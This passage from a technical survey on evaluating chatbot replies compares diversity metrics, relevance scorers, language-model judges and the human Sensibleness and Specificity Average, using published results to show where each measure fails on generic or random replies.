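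The standard measure of variety is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies divided by the total number produced. For single words it is

$$\text{distinct-1} = \frac{\text{different words}}{\text{all words}}$$

Suppose a model answers four messages with "I don't know". It has written 12 words using 3 different words, so distinct-1 is 3/12 = .25. If it answers eight messages the same way, distinct-1 halves to 3/24 = .125, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. Distinct-1 scores are therefore comparable only between test sets of equal size, and ideally between replies to the same messages.

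Csaky and colleagues found that the ratio also fell as they added more human replies to the set, because the total number of words keeps growing while the vocabulary limits the number of different ones. Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi (2025), in *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems*, had a language model play 100 invented interviewees and computed the ratio for content words. All 100 dialogues together scored .112, but the same dialogues scored between .198 and .242 when split into four groups of 25 by personality.

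The denominator for distinct-2 also varies between papers. Li and colleagues divided the number of different word pairs by the number of words, whereas most later papers divide by the number of pairs. Four copies of "I don't know" contain two different pairs, so they score 2/12 = .17 by the first method and 2/8 = .25 by the second.

Li and colleagues divided the number of distinct n-grams by the total number of words so that long replies would have no advantage. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that this puts long replies at a disadvantage. They drew sets of 2,000 sentences from OpenSubtitles, each set with a different sentence length, and distinct-1 fell sharply as the sentences got longer. It also fell when they drew the words from an artificial distribution that was the same at every length. Psycholinguists had seen the same problem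 decades earlier in children's speech, where the ratio drops as a child says more.

Liu and colleagues proposed expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). If a set contains $C$ words, $N$ of them different, and the vocabulary has $V$ words, then

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

The denominator is the expected number of different words in $C$ random draws from a vocabulary where every word is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the size Liu and colleagues used in their simulation, 12 draws give 11.998 different words on average. EAD for the four copies is therefore still .25, and for eight copies it is about half that. The correction only matters for large sets. If a set grows from 50,000 to 100,000 words without adding any new ones, distinct-1 halves but EAD falls by only 16%.

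To check EAD against human opinion, Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the variety of sets of 15 replies from ten dialogue systems. On DailyDialog, the ratings had a correlation of .67 with distinct-1 and .70 with EAD, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When only the order of the systems counted, the correlations were .42 and .62. EAD also did slightly better on OpenSubtitles. Ten systems are too few to draw firm conclusions from these gaps, and neither measure matched the ratings closely. The system that people rated third most varied on DailyDialog came third from the bottom on both measures. Liu and colleagues also warn that EAD still falls as text gets longer on Twitter data, possibly because the limit on post length makes people pack more into fewer words.

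### Word entropy, Ent-n and KL divergence

Distinct-1 gives every word the same weight, however common it is. Word entropy, as Csaky and colleagues compute it, takes account of how often each word occurs in the training data:

$$H_w = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{w\in U}\log_2 p(w)$$

Here $U$ is a reply, $|U|$ is its length in words, and $p(w)$ is the word's share of the training text. A word that makes up 1% of the text contributes 6.6 bits, and one that makes up 0.01% contributes 13.3. Replies built from common words score low, so the score is a reasonable proxy for blandness. However, "My sister is coming over for dinner" also scores low, even though it is specific, and a rare word raises the score even when it is misused.

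Some researchers multiply this average by the length of the reply to get utterance entropy, so a long reply can score high even if its words are common. On Twitter data, Csaky and colleagues' transformer averaged 6.89 bits per word, compared with 9.78 for people. But its replies averaged 20.6 words, compared with 14.0 for people, so its utterance entropy was 121 bits, fairly close to the human figure of 135.

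Zhang and colleagues noticed another gap in distinct-1. Suppose a set of 100 words contains only two different words, A and B. Distinct-1 is .02 whether each occurs 50 times or A occurs once and B 99 times, although most people would call the even split more varied. Their measure, Ent-n, is the entropy of the n-word sequences in the replies:

$$\text{Ent-}n = -\sum_{w}\frac{F(w)}{\sum_{v}F(v)}\log\frac{F(w)}{\sum_{v}F(v)}$$

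where $F(w)$ is the number of times the sequence $w$ occurs. With logarithms to base 2, the even split scores 1 bit and the uneven one 0.08. Unlike word entropy, Ent-n uses only the replies, so it doesn't depend on the training data. Four copies of "I don't know" and eight copies both have an Ent-1 of 1.58 bits, so plain repetition no longer changes the score. Varied text is another matter. A larger sample contains more of the rare sequences, which raises Ent-n, so the test sets still need to be the same size.

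The measures can disagree about the same replies. Zhang and colleagues tested several systems on 2,000 messages from Reddit:

| Replies from | distinct-1 | distinct-2 | Ent-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain encoder-decoder model | .040 | .153 | 6.81 |
| MMI re-ranking | .046 | .127 | 7.14 |
| Zhang and colleagues' best model | .054 | .220 | 8.13 |
| People | .129 | .616 | 9.57 |

MMI re-ranking scored better than the plain model on distinct-1 and Ent-4 but worse on distinct-2, so reporting only one of these measures could have made it look either better or worse. A much more reliable finding is that all three systems scored far from humans on every measure.

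Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared earlier as a part of the training loss, can also compare the words people use with the words a model uses. Csaky and colleagues compute it for each human reply $U$ and average the results:

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{w\in U}\log_2\frac{p_{\text{human}}(w)}{p_{\text{model}}(w)}$$

The two probabilities are the word's frequencies in the human replies and in the model's replies. A score of 0 means the frequencies are identical. If people use a word that the model never produces, the denominator is zero, so the evaluator must either skip such words or give them a small made-up frequency, and that choice affects the score. An advantage over distinct-n is that more variety doesn't automatically improve the score, and a model that produced a stream of rare words would score badly. But the measure ignores word order and which reply went with which message.

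### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU measures how much the replies overlap with one another. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, introduced it for systems that generate free-standing text. BLEU normally compares a model's text with human text, but here it compares each of the model's $M$ texts with all the others:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{BLEU}(T_i,\ \text{all the others})$$

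A high score means little variety, and a set of identical texts scores 1. Zhu and colleagues trained six models on image captions and found scores between .58 and .85 for sequences of up to four words. The most repetitive model also had the highest ordinary BLEU score against unseen human captions, so a model can produce the most human-like phrases while repeating them often.

Self-BLEU's running time grows with the square of the number of texts, according to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021). The 9,318 test replies in DailyDialog would need about 87 million comparisons. Scores also tend to rise with the size of the set, because each reply has more chances of a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't make clear how many sentences they used, and uses 1,000. *Self-Adversarial Learning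 with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that, because of a fault in the official code, only the first evaluation compares the texts with others from the same set. Older Self-BLEU scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) reports that some researchers found Self-BLEU poor at detecting mode collapse, in which a model repeatedly produces only a few outputs. Mode collapse is similar to the problem of generic replies in chatbots.

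### Random replies, an overfitted model and a translation system

Csaky and colleagues ran a control that few other papers include. Alongside their model, they scored the true replies in the DailyDialog test set and replies picked at random from the training data. They scored the model both when its loss on held-out conversations was lowest and after 150 passes through the training data, when it had clearly overfitted (learned its training examples so closely that it predicted new text worse).

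| | Model at lowest held-out loss | Overfitted model | Random replies | True replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length (words) | 8.6 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 14.1 |
| distinct-1 | .0290 | .0465 | .0577 | .0488 |
| distinct-2 | .149 | .297 | .379 | .362 |
| Word entropy (bits) | 7.30 | 7.98 | 8.40 | 8.39 |
| KL divergence | .330 | .036 | .030 | 0 |

The random replies scored slightly higher on distinct-1 than the true ones. They are human sentences, so it makes sense that they score much like true replies on any measure that ignores the message. Their lead may come from topic, since neighbouring replies in a real conversation share words and random ones mostly don't. A chatbot that ignored its users and repeated lines from the training data would pass every test in the table. Csaky and colleagues also computed measures that compare each reply with its message or with the true reply, and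 the random replies did worse than the models on those.

The overfitted model is harder to interpret. Its held-out loss reached its minimum after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps and then rose, but most of the scores kept improving until about 100,000 steps and then levelled off. Memorisation probably explains much of this. Of the roughly 72,000 distinct messages in DailyDialog, 60,000 occur with only one reply. A model that has memorised those pairs puts most of its probability on one specific reply, so a stock phrase loses the advantage it had in the Saturday example. Csaky and colleagues also point out that many test messages appear word for word in the training set.

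They thought the overfitted replies were often better, though sometimes too specific or irrelevant, and they left a human evaluation to later work. In one of their randomly chosen examples, the message offers something for thirty dollars after six months' use. The model at its lowest loss replied "that's fine", while the overfitted model asked "is it a long time to come to the station?", which is clearly worse but adds more to distinct-1.

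Li and colleagues' Twitter experiment did include human judges. It compared their best neural system, which re-ranked candidates by maximum mutual information, with two neural baselines and two older systems based on phrase-by-phrase translation. Five judges compared each pair of replies to 1,000 messages, with instructions to prefer the one more specific to the conversation. The last column gives the best neural system's average lead in those comparisons:

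| System | distinct-1 | distinct-2 | Lead of the best neural system over it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase-based translation | .098 | .351 | 0.29 |
| Translation with neural re-ranking | .101 | .358 | 0.28 |
| Neural, greedy search | .032 | .148 | 0.08 |
| Neural, beam search | .023 | .107 | 0.11 |
| Best neural system | .051 | .270 | – |

The translation system had about twice the distinct-1 of the best neural system, but the judges preferred the neural system by a wide margin. The translation system even lost to it by more than the plain beam-search model did, which had less than a quarter of the translation system's variety. The judges' instructions emphasized specific replies, which should have helped the translation system if its variety had been useful. Among the neural systems, higher variety did go with better ratings, so distinct-1 may be a fair guide for comparing similar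 systems but misleading for comparing different kinds.

Even among similar systems, a large gain in variety can make little difference to readers. Zhang and colleagues' best model scored 8.13 on Ent-4, against 7.14 for MMI re-ranking. Seven judges per message then compared the two systems' replies to 600 messages. They found the new model's reply more informative 51.6% of the time and more relevant 49.7% of the time.

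These counts can show that a system's variety has collapsed. On Cornell Movie-Dialogs, Csaky and colleagues' transformer had a distinct-1 of .00047, while human replies to the same messages had .040. Given the reply lengths, that is about four different words per 1,000 replies from the model and about 520 from people. No choice of tokenizer or denominator would close a gap that large, so an evaluator who finds one can stop measuring and look for the cause. A score near the human level rules out only this kind of failure, because random replies reach it too.

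### The same counts on newer models

Researchers still use these measures. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) recommends distinct-n for checking training data written by large language models, and *ReviewAgents* (2025) applies distinct-n and Self-BLEU to AI-written peer reviews.

Many newer papers instead sample several answers to one prompt and measure how much those answers differ. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) samples ten answers per prompt, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses Self-BLEU and distinct-2 to check whether a training method makes a model's answers more alike. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), models wrote the next turn of a conversation fifty times. Average Self-BLEU was .84 for GPT-mini, .82 for Gemini-flash with reasoning on and .71 with it off. The models worked from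 the same one-line summary of the turn each time, which accounts for some of the overlap.

High overlap of this kind doesn't mean that the replies are generic. A model that always gives its correct name has no variety on that question, but its answer is right. A model that chooses among the same ten bland replies for every message could look varied on each one. To find generic replies, an evaluator has to compare answers to different messages, as the papers on encoder-decoder models did.

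The order of the steps also affects the scores. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) removes duplicate replies before it computes distinct-n and Self-BLEU for each conversation. Nine copies of "I don't know" and one other reply therefore count as two replies, and the scores don't reflect the repetition.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) shows that distinct-n and Self-BLEU can barely change even when a model's output changes a good deal. It compares equal amounts of a model's text from before and after repeated training on its own output. In one setting, distinct-2, distinct-3 and Self-BLEU all moved by less than .024. Over the same texts, an entropy measure of the number of different items fell by 0.81 bits, while another that gives more weight to common items rose by 0.94.

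*MemBubble* (2026) addresses the "I haven't a clue" problem by counting meanings. A language model groups the answers to one question by the purpose they serve, and the score consists of the number of groups and an entropy that measures how evenly the answers are spread across them. This takes far more computation than counting words, and the result depends on how the model groups the answers.

The ratio of different words to all words is also used to check for repetition within a single reply. Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Oracle Has Spoken*, computed it for Pythia, a family of open language models, before and after training on conversations. On one dataset, the ratio for a model with 410 million parameters rose from .27 to .76, compared with .82 for human replies. The ratio and a measure of how much a reply echoes the prompt together explained about half of the variation in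 GPT-4's scores for turn-taking, but only 22% of the variation in its scores for recognising what the user wanted.

The counts match human judgments even less when the task is creative. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 200 short stories, half by people and half by language models. EAD had weak negative correlations with the ratings for originality, surprise and value, none of them statistically significant. Tutone and colleagues suggest that too much variation in vocabulary may make a story less coherent.

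## Scoring whether a reply is tied to its message

If a chatbot answered every message with a random line from its training data, its replies would look as varied as a person's on the counts described so far. To detect this, an evaluator has to score each reply together with the message it answers. Researchers do this in several ways, each of which can give a high score to some kind of bad reply.

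### Embedding similarity

The simplest approach checks whether the message and the reply are about the same topic. It uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that occur around it, so that "coffee" and "latte" get similar lists. Csaky and colleagues turn a sentence $U$ into a single list by taking a weighted average:

$$R(U) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{w\in U}\frac{0.001}{0.001+p(w)}\,E(w)$$

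Here $E(w)$ is the embedding of the word $w$, and $p(w)$ is the word's share of the training text. A word that makes up 1% of the text has a weight of 0.09, and one that makes up 0.001% has a weight of 0.99, so words like "the" count for little. The coherence score is the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Replies from | DailyDialog | Cornell | Twitter |
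| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model at lowest held-out loss | .538 | .671 | .659 |
| Random lines from the training data | .530 | .622 | .695 |
| People (the true replies) | .602 | .655 | .734 |

On DailyDialog, the scores of random and human replies differ by only .07, and the model's score is close to the random one. The result is worse on Cornell, where the model used about four different words per 1,000 replies yet scored higher than people did. Sentences made of common words may all end up near the same average, which would make a stock phrase fairly similar to everything.

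A reply that repeats the message word for word scores exactly 1. Good replies can score low because, as Csaky and colleagues point out, many adequate replies aren't similar to the message.

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation*, used a version that also removes the main component that sentence vectors share, which may be why unrelated sentences score near 0 in their examples. They then made the decoder favour words that were similar to the message. These are some of the replies to "Do you go get coffee often":

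| Weight on similarity | Reply | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | I do, when I am not playing the piano. | −.02 |
| 5 | I do, usually at starbucks. | .40 |
| 11 | Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc. | .72 |

The list of drinks gets the highest score, and the remark about the piano, which does answer the question, gets the lowest.

### Backward probability

The backward probability $p(S|T)$ is the probability of the message given the reply. To estimate it, an evaluator trains a second encoder-decoder model on the same conversations to predict the message from the reply. A reply that fits thousands of messages gives the model little information about which one it answers.

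In the Saturday example, "Seeing my sister" makes the question 200 times as likely as usual, and "I don't know" makes it 4 times as likely. On a log scale,

$$\log_2\frac{p(S|T)}{p(S)}$$

is 7.6 bits for "Seeing my sister" and 2 bits for "I don't know". Random replies score 0 or less on average. Dividing by $p(S)$ matters when the messages differ, because a common message is easy to guess whatever the reply. If two systems answer the same messages, $p(S)$ is the same for both, and the evaluator can simply compare the average of $\log p(S|T)$.

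Li and colleagues used a backward model to re-rank candidate replies. Scoring their system with that same model would be circular, so the evaluator needs one trained separately, ideally on other conversations.

A backward model may also give high scores to replies that echo the message, because repeating the message makes it easy to guess. A few of its keywords in any order would work nearly as well. The model will reward echoes only if it has learned to copy, which seems likely on Twitter data, where Ritter and colleagues' translation system learned to repeat posts.

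People can also try to match replies to messages. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (Lowe, Serban and colleagues, 2016) showed participants a conversation and five possible next lines, four of them taken at random from elsewhere in the data. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paid workers (145 took part) picked the true line 65.9% of the time for film dialogue and 74.1% for Twitter. Eight volunteers from a computer science department scored 69.7% and 88.4%, and a neural network scored 50.6% and 66.9%. The study suggests that film lines are harder because they are often short and generic and lack the context of the scene.

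So even the human replies in a film dataset are only loosely tied to their messages, and a chatbot trained on them shouldn't be expected to do better. The same design could test a chatbot's output by mixing its reply to one message with its replies to four others. If the chatbot always replied "I don't know", people could only guess which reply belonged to the message, and they would be right about 20% of the time.

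### Rare words

NIDF, or normalized inverse document frequency, measures how rare a word is. It ignores the message, but papers often use it as a measure of specificity. If a dataset contains $R$ replies and $c_w$ of them include the word $w$, then

$$\text{IDF}(w) = \log\frac{R}{c_w}, \qquad \text{NIDF}(w) = \frac{\text{IDF}(w)-\min \text{IDF}}{\max \text{IDF}-\min \text{IDF}}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the whole vocabulary, so the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1. A reply's score is the average of its words' scores. The maximum depends on the size of the dataset (a word that occurs in one reply out of a million is rarer than one that occurs in one out of a thousand), so scores from different datasets aren't comparable.

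See and colleagues give example replies to someone who says they are studying law:

| Reply | Average NIDF |
| --- | --- |
| Oh | 0.6% |
| That sounds like a lot of fun! | 17.1% |
| So you are a law student? | 18.3% |
| That sounds like a lot of fun | 18.4% |
| I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test | 38.5% |
| Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui […] | 71.9% |

The nonsense in the bottom row scores highest by far. In the middle rows, the question about being a law student scores slightly below a stock compliment, which is an equally serious problem for the measure. The compliment gained 1.3 points just by losing its exclamation mark, a very common symbol. NIDF is useful for spotting a system that writes only common words, but small differences between replies mean little.

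### Overlap with the reference reply

BLEU is the usual overlap score. If $P_n$ is the share of the reply's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_n\right)$$

where $b$ is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "I might see a movie" and the system replies "I might stay home". Half of its words and a third of its word pairs match, and $b$ is 0.78, so BLEU-2 is 0.32, although the plans are quite different.

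A sensible reply can also score 0. In an example from Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, one speaker suggests seeing a film. The human reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and the system agrees enthusiastically and mentions a film about Turing. Both answers are fine, but they have no words in common. This is the one-to-many property at work. (This is a different Liu from the one whose team proposed EAD.)

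Liu and colleagues then tested such measures against human opinion. They recruited 25 volunteers from a computer science department and dropped two whose ratings agreed too little with the others'. For each of two datasets, the volunteers rated 100 replies from 1 to 5. These were five replies to each of 20 conversations: one random line, two from search-based systems, one from a neural generator and one written by a person. The datasets were Twitter and technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare the rank order of two sets of scores (1 means the same order and 0 no relationship):

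| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-2 | .36 | .04 |
| BLEU-4 | .34 | .12 |
| METEOR | .19 | .06 |
| ROUGE (another overlap measure) | .12 | .05 |
| Average word embedding | .23 | −.14 |

None of the Ubuntu figures is statistically significant. The volunteers' ratings were consistent. When the researchers split the volunteers into two random halves, the halves' ratings had a correlation of about .95 on both datasets.

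Even the .36 correlation is doubtful. With 100 replies, its 95% interval runs from about .17 to .52, and the correlation fell to .20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) later reanalysed the same ratings after deleting a speaker marker from the start of every line, and found that the overlap measures did worse. On the paper's own larger set of 4,104 rated Twitter replies, BLEU-2's correlation was only .04.

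Embedding scores compare the reply with the reference by meaning, so they should be less sensitive to wording. The average version takes the cosine similarity of the two sentences' mean word vectors. Greedy matching pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other sentence, and vector extrema represents each sentence by the most extreme value in each dimension of its word vectors. On Twitter, all three had correlations with human ratings between .21 and .23. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user writes about feeling sadder than ever, and the system replies that it is "so happy for you". The embedding measures gave this reply a high score, perhaps because "happy" is close to "welcome", which is in the human reply.

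These measures can also show clear differences between systems when those differences mean very little. Liu and colleagues found that embedding scores separated older systems from newer ones with narrow error margins on both datasets, including Ubuntu, where the scores had no detectable relationship with people's ratings. Csaky and colleagues found that random replies scored higher than their trained model on BLEU-2 (.075 against .067) on Twitter data.

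Adding more reference replies helps only to a point. Sordoni and colleagues retrieved 15 extra references per message from elsewhere in their data. Liu and colleagues report that deltaBLEU, a BLEU variant that uses several human-rated references, correlated weakly to moderately with human judgments, and that ordinary BLEU did not do well even with several references.

Scores that reward exact matches with human references also favour a stock phrase over each specific reply, for the same reason that beam search does. Suppose an evaluator collects 15 human answers to the Saturday question as references. A specific reply such as "Seeing my sister" has a 6% chance of being among them, while "I don't know" has a 26% chance.

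### Scorers trained for dialogue

Overlap scores ignore the message, so another approach is to train a model to judge how well a reply fits it. *RUBER* (2017) combines a score for similarity to the reference with a score for how well the reply suits the message. It learns the second score from the conversations themselves, using real pairs as good examples and randomly matched pairs as bad ones, so it needs no human ratings. But a stock phrase fits most messages, so learning to tell real pairs from random ones doesn't teach the model to mark it down much.

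ADEM, the scorer from Lowe and colleagues, learns from ratings instead. Workers on a crowdsourcing site rated how appropriate the 4,104 replies were. A network pretrained on dialogue turns the conversation so far, the reference and the reply into vectors $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{t}$, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{s}^\top M\,\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{r}^\top N\,\mathbf{t} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

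Training adjusts the matrices $M$ and $N$ to bring the score close to the human rating, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keep the score between roughly 1 and 5. On 616 held-out replies, ADEM had a Spearman correlation of .43 with the ratings, compared with .05 for BLEU-2. A version without the reference reached .37, so most of the improvement over BLEU-2 doesn't depend on having a reference.

However, the workers rated appropriateness, and "I don't know" is often appropriate. Lowe and colleagues note that people tend to rate short replies higher because they are often generic and so more likely to suit the context. They balanced the training data to keep ADEM from relying on length, but balancing doesn't remove a preference for generic wording from the ratings.

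Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, found that the problem goes further. They gave ADEM Twitter conversations whose true replies people had rated 4 or higher on average, and then changed the replies:

| Reply given to ADEM | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| The true reply | 2.75 |
| The true reply with its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| "I will do", whatever the message | 2.69 |
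| The message repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?", whatever the message | 3.18 |

ADEM gave both a fixed greeting and an echo higher scores than the real replies. The standard deviation of its scores was only about 0.34, so it barely separated good replies from bad ones, and where it did, it ranked them in the wrong order. Sai and colleagues attribute this to ADEM's formula. For a given message and reference, the score is a linear function of the reply's vector, and the reply vectors are close together. A phrase whose vector points in the right general direction may therefore score well with nearly any message.

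Later scorers moved away from a single trained rating. *USR* (2020) needs neither reference replies nor human ratings. It combines separate models for qualities such as naturalness and interest, with weights that the evaluator can change. Mehri and Eskenazi published FED the same year. It scores a conversation by the probability that a pretrained dialogue model assigns to possible next remarks from the user, such as a compliment or a complaint about the reply. Both can report specific qualities separately, which is more useful for diagnosing a dull system than ADEM's single number. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) describes several successors to RUBER, including one that chooses its mismatched training pairs more carefully, a sensible response to the weakness of random mismatches.

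### Language models as judges

An evaluator can now give a large language model the message and the reply, with a written instruction to return a score or a yes-or-no answer. This is much more flexible than using a trained scorer, because the evaluator can ask about stock replies in one sentence. Whether the model's answers agree with people's depends heavily on the question.

Model judges often agree only modestly with people on single replies. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with people on 50 samples from DailyDialog and found a correlation of about .35 for both intention and style, even after extensive work on the prompt. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026) studied conversations among several people and found a correlation of .56 between human ratings and the average of three model judges, across 2,400 ratings.

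Model judges do better on narrow questions. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), judges chose from fixed labels, and Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority of five human experts 89% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 77% to 88% of the time. Comparing whole systems is also easier than scoring one conversation. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) had people rate 360 conversations with coding assistants. Its judge agreed only moderately with them on the coherence of single conversations, but it correctly ordered 84% of the pairs of systems that people clearly distinguished.

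Subtle faults are hard to detect. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had experts mark eight kinds of fault in 600 conversations in six languages, then tested a dozen models as judges. The models recognised faultless conversations about as well as people did. But in detecting a lack of empathy or common sense, even the best scored below .4 on F1, which combines how many of the faults a judge finds with how many of the faults it reports are real. The eight faults include irrelevance and repetition but not genericness, so a bland reply that is on topic could pass all of them.

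When a judge gives several scores, they may all measure the same thing. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate turn-taking, intent recognition, coherence and reference tracking in a single prompt, and the four scores had correlations of .90 to .99 with each other. All four skills may have improved together during training, but a "specificity" score from such a prompt could also just reflect overall quality. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high agreement between model judges and people, with no clear difference between categories, which leaves the same doubt. Asking about specificity in its own prompt is a simple precaution.

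Raw agreement can also flatter a judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On a common set of paired chatbot answers, the best of 21 judges agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only .51. The raw figure leaves out ties, so chance probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The correction matters for generic replies because they may be rare in a good system. If 5% of replies are generic, a judge that never flags any is right 95% of the time and has a kappa of 0.

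Length bias is the most relevant fault here because generic replies are usually short. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −.04 for GPT-4o and −.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Norman and colleagues included all five of Soumik's models among their 21 judges but found almost no relationship between length and verdict (correlations below .011). Their pairs were ordinary answers, so the bias may only appear when the extra length is padding.

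People also prefer longer replies. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken dialogue, this preference was 12.9% among people and 17.3% among model judges. Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests, where four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose.

Detail can also mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that compare answers to questions about images. They did reasonably well on the original data, where the more informative answer was wrong 32% of the time. When that share was raised to 50%, their accuracy fell to just above chance.

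A judge with these leanings will usually give "I don't know" a low score, but partly because it is short. A stock reply of three polite sentences could score much higher, and a reply with an invented detail could score higher still.

### Which scores to combine

No single score here catches every kind of bad reply, so a sensible set uses measures that fail on different ones:

- **Variety:** distinct-2 and the repeat share, both from the replies alone.
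- **Backward probability:** the average of $\log p(S|T)$ from a separately trained model.
- **Copying:** the longest run of words, gaps allowed, that the reply shares with the message in the same order, divided by the reply's length. Chen and colleagues found averages of .06 to .15 for the reference replies in three datasets (ChatGPT wrote some of those replies), and an echo scores 1.
- **Sense:** a yes-or-no question to a model judge about whether the reply makes sense as an answer, with a sample checked by people.

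| Pair of scores | Rules out | Can still let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety and backward probability | Stock phrases, random human sentences | Echoes, lists of topic words |
| Variety and copying | Stock phrases, echoes | Random human sentences |
| Variety and sense | Stock phrases, strings of rare words | The same non-answer in many wordings |
| Backward probability and copying | Random sentences, echoes | Lists of new topic words |
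| Backward probability and sense | Random sentences, lists of topic words, most non-answers | Echoes phrased as questions |
| Copying and sense | Echoes, nonsense | Stock phrases |

If there is only time for two scores, backward probability and sense are probably the best pair, because the problems neither detects are easy to spot by eye. NIDF is a reasonable extra check on vocabulary. BLEU against one reference adds almost nothing in open conversation, though it may still suit narrow tasks where the right wording varies little.

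Before relying on any of these scores, the evaluator should test it on four sets of replies to the test messages: the true replies, random human lines, the messages repeated back, and one stock phrase used for every message. This check takes minutes, and ADEM would have failed it on two of the four sets.

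## Asking people to judge sense and specificity

People notice faults that automatic scores miss, such as a compliment that would suit anyone or a list of drinks in place of an answer. But their judgments depend on what the evaluator shows them and how the question is worded, so the gap between two chatbots' scores can be small under one method and large under another.

An evaluator has to decide whether judges will rate one system on a scale or choose between two, whether they will judge single replies or whole conversations, and whether the messages will come from a fixed set or people will write their own. The evaluator also has to decide how to word the question.

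*ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) describes some of the trade-offs in human evaluation. Choosing between two single replies is quick, and a strict judge and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply. But a judge who sees only one turn can't tell that a chatbot keeps repeating itself. Judges can notice the repetition when they rate a whole conversation, but this takes longer because each judge has to hold the conversation first, and one judge may give a 3 where another would give a 4. *ACUTE-EVAL* introduces a method meant to combine the benefits of both, in which judges see two complete conversations and choose between the speakers.

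### Sense first, then specificity

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, proposed the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) to evaluate Meena, a chatbot that Google trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. The version with fixed messages works like this:

1. Collect conversations that stop just before a reply. Meena's set had 1,477 of them, each one to three turns long, built up from single messages such as "How are you?"
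2. Have the chatbot reply to each one.
3. Show each reply, with its conversation, to five crowd workers and ask whether it makes sense. They should answer no if anything seems off, including a factual error.
4. If a worker says yes, ask whether the reply is specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other messages. A remark about Roger Federer would count as specific.
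5. Count every reply that doesn't make sense as not specific.
6. Work out the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones, and take the mean.

In the free-chat version, workers talk to the chatbot about anything they like for 14 to 28 turns and label each of its replies as they go. Adiwardana and colleagues aimed for at least 100 conversations per system.

To show why one question isn't enough, they built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers labelled 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft, so an evaluation that asked only about sense would have ranked GenericBot higher. But none of GenericBot's replies were labelled specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so GenericBot's SSA was 35% and DialoGPT's was 51%.

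GenericBot's failures also show that a stock phrase isn't always safe. Workers accepted "I don't know" as an answer to a question about the speaker's favourite island, but rejected it when the speaker had already chosen Fiji and was asked what was nice about it.

The table also includes human replies and three other chatbots. Cleverbot and Mitsuku are English-language web chatbots, and XiaoIce uses Mandarin. The last column is the second percentage divided by the first.

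| Replies from | Messages | Sensible | Specific | SSA | Share of sensible replies that are specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenericBot | Fixed | 70% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| DialoGPT | Fixed | 62% | 39% | 51% | 63% |
| People | Fixed | 94% | 69% | 82% | 73% |
| XiaoIce | Free chat | 45% | 17% | 31% | 38% |
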